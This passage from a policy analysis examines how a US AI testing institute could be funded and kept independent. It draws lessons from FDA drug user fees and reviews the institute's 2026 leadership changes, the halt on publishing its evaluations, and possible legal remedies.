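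The most detailed study of researchers' ties to industry concerns social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in leading journals. Of these, 49% had an author with recent industry funding, collaboration or employment covered by the journals' disclosure rules, but readers could identify industry links from the article itself in only 20% of the 295. Papers with ties were especially common in research on people who share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms work. This pattern is what one would expect if platforms preferred to fund research that blames users, but the study can't show that company money caused it.

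*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how outside money can shape a research agenda without anyone changing a result. Suppose ten teams study how criminals misuse AI models and ten study whether developers' own design choices cause harm. A developer funds eight of the first group and two of the second, and doesn't interfere with their work. Five years later, the first group will have more papers, more students and more seats on the committees that award grants, even though every researcher has been honest.

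AI companies' own safety research seems to have a similar gap. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) classifies 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with risks in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice. The universities' share was only 6%, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation. Academics also lack data on how people use the models, because developers hold those records. An institute that wanted to fill this gap would need access to the records as well as money.

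### How drug companies pay for drug reviews

Before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had long backlogs of new drug applications, and companies couldn't predict when they would get an answer. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge drug companies and spend the money on reviews. In return, the agency promised to meet performance goals, according to American Action Forum's *Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement*. Congress has renewed the law every five years, and the current version expires on 30 September 2027.

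A company pays one fee when it applies for approval and another each year for every approved prescription drug it sells, with some exemptions. The FDA aims to get 80% of the fee revenue from the annual fees. FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* stresses that these fees are "not a fee for service". The agency pools the money, so reviewers' salaries don't depend on approving any one company's drug.

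In fiscal 2025 the FDA spent $1.36 billion from the fees and $399 million from Congress on reviewing drugs, so the fees covered 77% of the total. *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, puts the share at roughly 70%. Across the whole agency, which also charges fees for other products, fee revenue rose by more than 30% between 2021 and 2026, while appropriations rose by about 2% (Congressional Research Service, *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget*, 2026).

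Congress tried to stop the fees from replacing public money. The FDA can collect and spend them only if its general appropriation and its spending of public money on drug reviews stay above their inflation-adjusted 1997 levels. But both minimums are now well below actual funding. In 2025 the agency had to spend at least $288 million of public money on reviews and spent $399 million. It could have cut that spending by 28%, and Congress could have cut the general appropriation by more than half, without going below either minimum.

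Protecting one programme can also hurt another. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* reports that FDA employees worried the House's 2026 funding bill would force them to cut work that fees don't support so they could reach required spending minimums elsewhere. An AI institute with a similar rule might keep up its pre-release tests for developers by dropping a study that no developer had asked for.

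### What the companies get to negotiate

The FDA and the drug industry negotiate goals before each renewal of the user fee law, and the agency sets them out in a commitment letter. The letter covers review deadlines, meetings with companies, recruitment and data systems. The best-known goals give the agency about ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one. The public also takes part, for example through FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, and Congress has to pass the renewal. However, the companies are present when officials discuss how to spend the money.

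The latest talks began in late 2025. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that at a session in February 2026, industry representatives asked why the FDA's payroll spending from the fees had risen in a year when it cut staff. The question is reasonable, since industry pays most of the bill. The two sides also agreed to continue a programme on how to measure whether treatments for rare diseases work. The companies can therefore influence which kinds of work the agency expands, even though they can't decide whether it approves a particular drug.

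The fees came with much faster reviews. Approvals that had typically taken more than two years in the early 1990s took little more than one by the early 2000s. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, says the United States has largely eliminated its delay in getting new medicines and is now routinely among the first countries to approve them. The law brought in money and deadlines together, so we can't tell from this case how much either would have achieved alone.

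Critics have worried that reviewers rush to approve drugs as a deadline approaches. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before their deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data and analysis. Even if the pattern is real, the drugs approved just before their deadlines may have been more difficult cases, which would have taken longer to review and had more safety problems anyway.

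The FDA's reviewers still don't approve applications automatically. Of the applications filed in fiscal 2024, the agency approved 76% of priority ones and 68% of standard ones in the first round of review, according to its preliminary figures. Many companies therefore paid the fee and didn't get first-round approval, though these rates don't measure whether the agency approved the right drugs.

The effect on the agency's agenda is easier to see. For the first decade, the law restricted the fees to work before approval, the stage that companies most wanted to speed up. In 2002, Congress let the FDA spend some of the fees on watching for problems after approval. An AI institute could end up in the same position if a fee paid only for tests before release, because some risks appear only after millions of people have used a model.

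Relying on fees also makes the FDA vulnerable when the law authorizing them comes up for renewal. BIO warns that the agency will lose its authority to collect fees if Congress lets the law lapse. At the end of fiscal 2025, the FDA had $414 million in unspent fees, but it still lacked an appropriation for about $78 million of that. The remaining $336 million would last about three months at that year's rate of spending. Congress therefore has a strong reason to renew the law on time, and the companies know that the agency needs a deal at least as much as they do.

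### Why an agency can't simply keep outside money

A US official who receives money for the government normally has to put it in the Treasury, and only Congress can let an agency spend it. If a developer sent the US institute $5 million for tests, the institute normally couldn't add it to its budget without Congress's permission. Agencies also can't use outside money to get around the limits of their appropriations, because a company could then pay for work that Congress had decided not to fund.

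Congress has made many exceptions. Each year's spending law sets the amount of drug fees the FDA may collect. Congress also lets NIST charge for calibrating instruments and lets federal laboratories accept money from partners under the research agreements that consortium members sign. Some agencies can also accept gifts. The health department, for example, may accept gifts "made unconditionally", which at least formally prevents a donor from buying a particular study.

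These rules protect Congress's control over spending more than they protect an agency's choice of research questions. A law could easily make an exception that lets an institute accept gifts with conditions, and even a gift with no formal conditions can influence an official who hopes for another one next year. So the terms of the exception matter more than whether the institute has one.

### Four ways to bring money in

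The table shows who would choose the projects under each option for the US institute. It covers both existing arrangements and proposals, so the strength of some safeguards would depend on a future law.

| Source of money | Who picks the projects | Main safeguard | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST Foundation | The foundation's board, working with NIST | Named donors with no say over projects | Yes |
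| Levy on developers | The institute, within limits set by Congress | Compulsory payments into one pool | Yes |
| Paid work for other agencies | The agency that buys the work | No company pays | No |
| Joint research fund | The institute, if it runs the selection | Several funders and a public selector | Depends on who holds the money |

**A NIST Foundation** would be a non-profit that raises money from companies, philanthropists and others to support the agency. The EPIC Act would create one. According to the Institute for Progress, the bill's sponsors introduced it in the previous Congress and again in this one. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

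Foundations that support federal agencies can raise a lot of money. The one for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has raised $2.2 billion since 1995, according to FAS's *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate*. That averages roughly $75 million a year, though the foundation raised unusually large sums during the pandemic. A NIST Foundation could pay for research fellowships, prizes for new tests, and quick evaluations of new models, but it would take time to set up. Congress authorized a foundation for the energy department in August 2022, and it didn't get its first board until May 2024.

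Donors have caused trouble at such foundations before. The National Football League allegedly tried to influence who would carry out a government study it was funding on a brain disease linked to repeated blows to the head. Coca-Cola gave the CDC's foundation money for work on obesity and diet, a subject in which it had an obvious interest. Both gifts went through a separate charity, which did not prevent the conflict of interest.

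FAS proposes that donors to a NIST Foundation should have no say over projects, declare any interest in the work they want to fund, and not be allowed to give anonymously. These rules are sensible, but disclosure is less reliable than it seems. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) checked journal editors' CVs and found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which the editors had received company funding. A foundation should therefore publish its own list of gifts instead of relying on researchers to report them.

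FAS's rules would also still let donors choose which subjects to fund. A developer could give $10 million for cybersecurity and nothing for research on how chatbots affect children, and so influence the agenda without choosing any project. Accepting only unrestricted gifts would prevent this but would probably raise less money. It may be better to accept gifts for fellowships, which help the institute whatever it studies, and to pay for tests of donors' own models only with public money.

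**A levy on developers** would work more like the drug fees. Six large developers could cover the Institute for Progress's full $84 million budget by paying $14 million each. Because the payments would be compulsory, no company could punish the institute for a bad report by withdrawing its share. This is the main advantage over the voluntary funds that developers have proposed for outside evaluators.

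The levy should be an annual charge rather than a fee for each test. Testing is voluntary, so a developer that had to pay $2 million each time it submitted a model would have another reason not to submit one. With an annual charge, it would pay the same either way. Congress could base the charge on revenue from AI so that a small company would owe less than a large one.

The harder problem is what the companies would ask for in return. Drug companies got deadlines, and AI developers would probably want fast, predictable tests before release. If the institute promised those tests, they could easily take up most of its staff's time. Congress could reserve part of the levy for questions the institute chooses itself. A fifth of $84 million, for instance, would be $16.8 million, more than the institute's whole budget in 2026. Congress could also require public funding to rise with the levy, so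 that the minimum appropriation didn't become as easy to meet as the FDA's. Without such a rule, appropriators might provide a dollar less for each new dollar from developers.

**Paid work for other agencies** is the only option the institute can use immediately without taking company money. The Economy Act generally requires the buying agency to pay the actual cost, so the institute can't charge extra to fund its own research. If ten of its 35 staff spend a year testing a chatbot for the tax authorities, 25 are left for everything else.

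Paid work can still help the institute if it chooses its customers carefully. A test it builds to check whether one agency's AI agent leaks private records could be useful for many other models. The agreement should let the institute reuse the test and publish the method. The institute should turn down work that needs new staff for only a few months, because it would then need another customer to keep paying them.

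**A joint research fund** lets several funders support outside researchers through one selection process. The UK institute leads the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. When it launched in 2025, its partners included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business as well as public bodies and philanthropists. If the government runs the selection, a company can contribute money without choosing which projects receive it.

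The arrangement also protects the institute's own testing fairly well. If a company left, the fund would make fewer grants, but the company's money wouldn't be paying the people who test its models. The fund would be more open to influence if a company gave computing instead of cash, because whoever provides a project's computing has some influence over the project.

The fund's subject may be a bigger limit than its selection process. Strauss and colleagues found that alignment is one of the areas where AI companies already concentrate their research, and a developer can use the results to make a better product. More public research on alignment is still worthwhile, since companies may keep their best findings to themselves. But a company that pays for alignment research might not contribute to a fund for research on how its chatbot affects lonely users. The institute would have to pay for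 that research from its own budget or persuade Congress to fund it.

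## Does public funding make an institute independent?

A publicly funded institute doesn't depend on sponsors, but it still needs developers to share their models and the government to let it work. Between April and July 2026, the US institute lost two directors and permission to publish its model assessments, while its budget stayed the same. More money would not have prevented any of this. A legal duty to publish would probably have helped most, though it would not have kept either director in the job.

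### What developers have agreed to

The US institute signed its first voluntary testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the White House's AI Action Plan. The table compares the terms in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* with those in its *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

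| Term | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Yes, to major new models | Yes |
| Access after release | Yes | Yes |
| Research | Ways to test for risks and reduce them | Capabilities and security |
| Models with safeguards off | Not mentioned | Developers often provide them |
| Testing on classified systems | Not mentioned | Yes |
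| Other participants | The UK institute, in giving feedback | Testers from other US agencies |
| Who can end the agreement | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The last row matters most for independence. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the 2024 memoranda as not legally binding, so a developer could presumably stop sharing its models at any time without breaking the law. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* also calls the testing voluntary. It describes the five companies as all the major American developers of advanced models, though Meta is not among them.

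Voluntary access has produced results. NIST (2025) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both described security improvements they made because of tests by the US and UK institutes. By May 2026 the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

Developers also have reasons to keep cooperating. They get expert testing, including from people with security clearances whom they couldn't easily hire. They may be trying to avoid stricter oversight, since the May agreements came a day after reports that the administration was considering a compulsory review of new models. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

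But a developer can make an agreement less useful without ending it. Suppose a test of AI agents takes three weeks and a set of short questions takes two days. A developer that hands over its model five days before release has still given early access, but the institute only has time for the short questions. If the institute complains, the developer might give it even less time with the next model.

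The public can't easily check whether the agreements are working, or even whether they still exist. The Commerce Department removed the announcement of the 2026 agreements from its website within a week of making it, according to *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. The link first led to an error message and later to the institute's own site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal. Two unnamed sources told Transformer that summer that the institute was still testing advanced models, so the tests seem to have continued.

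### What an institute can study without permission

An institute that loses access can still study open-weight models thoroughly. Its staff can run a downloaded model on their own computers, remove its safeguards with further training, and repeat a test as often as their budget allows. The developer doesn't see what they test and can't punish the institute for publishing the results.

The results are less informative about closed models. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by, say, nine months, then an open-weight model that can plan a cyberattack today suggests that the best closed models could do so nine months ago. But officials want to know what the newest closed model will do before its release, and they can't learn that from testing open-weight models.

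Once a developer has released a closed model, the institute can also open an account like any other customer. This is enough to find out how the public version behaves, but the safeguards will be on, and the developer may change the model halfway through a test. The developer can see the questions, and its terms of service may forbid attempts to break the safeguards.

In November 2026, New York State launched a testing programme at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists and computing power from a $500 million public-private partnership. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly. State law will soon require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which will give the scientists more information but not access to unreleased models.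 The programme has more scientists than the US institute has staff, so it is limited more by access than by staffing.

Even when developers are willing to share their models, an institute in a country without leading developers depends on the developers' home government as well as its own. In September, the Trump administration asked developers to withhold new models from the UK institute. It had reversed the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relays the Telegraph's reporting.

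### What happened to the US institute in 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lasted four days as the institute's director. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware.

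The Commerce Department's version is milder. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department chose Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities, and that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and neither mentions any doubt about Burns's ability to do the job.

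Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Lutnick reportedly invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the institute. CNA reported this in October, citing The Information, whose source was an unnamed senior Commerce official. If the report is true, the White House was helping to run the institute at Lutnick's request before the summer's disputes.

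The executive order of 2 June is public. It told the NSA and other agencies to measure models' cyber capabilities. It also lets the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, as Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, noted in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios. The administration finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

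A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the institute to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. The Journal cited several unnamed people familiar with the matter (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), from The Standing, an unofficial tracker, names Cairncross as one of the officials responsible and says the halt would last until agencies had carried out the June order. Its account needs some caution because it says the institute published more than 40 evaluations, whereas NIST had claimed only to have completed that many.

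In his letter of 26 June, Budd argued that publishing findings helps outside researchers and warns American companies away from insecure Chinese models, and he asked the two officials to let the institute publish "to the extent possible". He also praised the NSA's expertise and supported the administration's efforts to protect critical infrastructure, so his objection is hard to dismiss as hostility to the president or to secrecy in general.

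That same month the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The institute, which is part of that department, seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline. Yet Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders, in which the tests had little influence. The institute also had only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Much of this account comes from press reports about private discussions.

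The institute played a somewhat larger part in what followed. According to a Politico report cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, Fall led talks with senior Anthropic executives on restoring access. But Transformer attributes the policy change to pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) adds that Wiles had listened to Bessent's concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. By 27 June Lutnick had decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" and allowed Anthropic to release Mythos to companies and agencies (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*).

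Fall resigned in July, a Commerce spokesperson confirmed, but officials gave no public reason. An unnamed department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). But in April the department had announced Fall as the "next Director" who would bring the institute scientific leadership, which seems inconsistent with a three-month appointment.

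On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the three other officials named to it come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. None comes from the Commerce Department. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, as saying it was still unclear whether Clayton's new role would include reviewing the most advanced models.

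Eight days later, a report described a plan to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. An unnamed White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the White House had an informal version of this arrangement under way. The article, carried by La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, attributes this to two former officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute.

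The resignation, the executive order and the export controls are well documented. The reasons for Burns's removal, the order to stop publishing and the new reporting arrangements rest mainly on anonymous sources, but several independent accounts are broadly consistent, and the gap in published assessments is publicly visible.

### Does closeness to the White House help?

Critics fear that officials who report to the White House will soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry or the president. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy. He worried that this would overshadow risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. An institute could usually publish on these subjects without helping an attacker.

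Other people think that working closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The export decision partly supports them. The institute had relevant test results, but the advisers who mattered to the decision worked elsewhere, and an official with an office in the White House might have got the results to them in time. Still, it is unclear whether the advisers ignored the results or never saw them, and a White House office would help much more if they never saw them.

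Britain is a useful test of this second view because its institute has had close ties to the prime minister's office for years. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the prime minister. According to Transformer, the institute feeds its findings into regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. It kept publishing throughout. So an institute close to a head of government can also have influence and money, and report openly.

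But the two arrangements differ. Leung took technical advice to the prime minister, and there is no public sign that his office decided which findings the institute could release. Under the American plan, three officials would take direction from the White House, and one of their two supervisors would be Cairncross, who reportedly helped order the halt on publishing. Budd evidently thought Cairncross and Kratsios could lift it, since he addressed his request to them.

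British ministers also have less to lose from an unwelcome report than the Trump administration, which has made American leadership in AI a central aim. Most of the models the British institute tests come from American companies, so a report of weak safeguards rarely embarrasses a leading British company or contradicts a minister's promise to win the AI race. A better comparison would be a British report that damaged the government's own plans, such as one on an AI system it had just bought for hospitals, but no such case seems to have come up.

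It is also too early to credit the White House with more money. The administration asked for $27 million before anyone reported the plan to move the three officials, so the move can't have caused the request. The optimists would have a stronger case if the final budget included the increase and the institute again published assessments of American models, including unflattering ones.

### Which remedies would have changed what happened

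A founding statute is the remedy closest to being enacted. The bill that the House Science Committee approved in June would write the institute into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call. A law that listed the institute's duties in enough detail would have stopped Lutnick from rewriting them with a press statement in 2025. A statute would also make the institute harder to abolish, which might help it recruit.

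The statute would have done much less about the events of 2026. A president can give new work to the NSA without changing the institute's duties, and a secretary can replace the director just as easily when the post is established in law. A firm legal basis did not stop FAA managers from overruling their engineers. The provisions that would have mattered this year are a fixed term for the director and a duty to publish, and Roll Call's account of the bill mentions neither.

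The law could give the director a five-year term and allow dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity. Burns's past employer would then not have been a legal reason to dismiss him after four days. But if the Commerce Department is right that he was still completing the formalities, the protection might not have started, so the law would need to specify exactly when a term begins. It could not have kept Fall, who resigned, but it could limit the damage from a resignation by making a technical deputy the automatic stand-in and setting a deadline for choosing a successor.

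The Constitution is a bigger obstacle to protecting the director from dismissal. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of a consumer finance regulator from dismissal by the president. The institute's director has no regulatory powers and holds a lower rank, which may make protection easier to defend, but a court could still strike it down. A weaker rule would require the secretary to give Congress written reasons before dismissing a director. Officials might have hesitated to cite a director's past work for Anthropic as a written reason.

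A duty to publish would have addressed the June halt directly. For example, a law could require the institute to publish a summary of each assessment within 60 days of a model's release. The summary could leave out details that would help an attacker, and the developer would have had time to fix any weakness. The British institute already does roughly this by choice.

Such a duty would need a security exception, and a government that wanted secrecy would use it often. The law could therefore make the institute report how many models it had tested, how many assessments it had withheld and who had decided to withhold each one. If it tested 12 models and published three assessments, Congress could ask about the other nine. Even before the halt, the public saw only a small part of the work. The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, but NIST's budget plan assumed about four published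 reports a year on leading models unless the institute got extra money.

Some developers might share less if they knew a summary would follow. This matters while access is voluntary, but several have accepted such summaries in Britain. They may also prefer a fixed rule to one that changes with each new minister.

Multi-year funding would have spared the institute the stopgap budget that began in October and made it easier to offer permanent jobs. It would not have prevented any of the leadership, publication or White House events. The British institute had a four-year spending plan in 2026, but a new prime minister still moved it to another department, and the US government still interrupted its access to models. A longer budget mainly protects an institute from threats to cut its funding. Officials don't seem to have needed that threat in 2026, because they could get what they wanted by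 giving instructions.

A legal right of access to models would end the dependence on developers' goodwill. It would also have put the terms of access into a public law, where deleting a web page would not affect them. But no American developer is known to have refused the US institute a model, so the right would guard against a failure that hasn't clearly happened yet. A US law also would not have restored the British institute's access in September, because it would give rights to a US body.

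Compulsory access could make things worse if the institute stayed as exposed to politics as it is now. The administration was in open conflict with Anthropic for much of 2026. Officials with the power to demand Anthropic's next model could have ordered test after test to delay it, while leaving a friendlier company alone. A good access law would therefore apply the same rules to every developer above a certain size, set a deadline for finishing the tests, and be paired with a duty to publish. Developers might accept such a law more readily than an open-ended power, though Trump's opposition to new AI regulation makes either unlikely soon.

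Moving the institute out of NIST is the most ambitious idea and the least certain to help. The House bill calls for a study of whether to move it to another Commerce office or make it a separate agency within the department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have also considered the energy, defence and state departments. They argue that Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with publishing bad news about a major industry.

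The energy department has the best claim of the three because it has supercomputers, secure laboratories and existing agreements with AI companies. The defence department has expertise in military uses but was in dispute with Anthropic, so the company would have had good reason to withhold its models. The state department has diplomatic expertise but would have to build almost all the technical capacity from nothing.

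None of these moves would clearly have prevented any event in 2026. A separate agency might have had more influence on the decision on Anthropic's exports, because its head could have gone straight to the secretary instead of through NIST. But the heads of all these departments answer to the president, so the White House could have removed a director or stopped a publication in any of them. The institute would also lose daily contact with NIST's statisticians and chemists, and some of the reputation for neutral measurement that makes companies willing to work with it.
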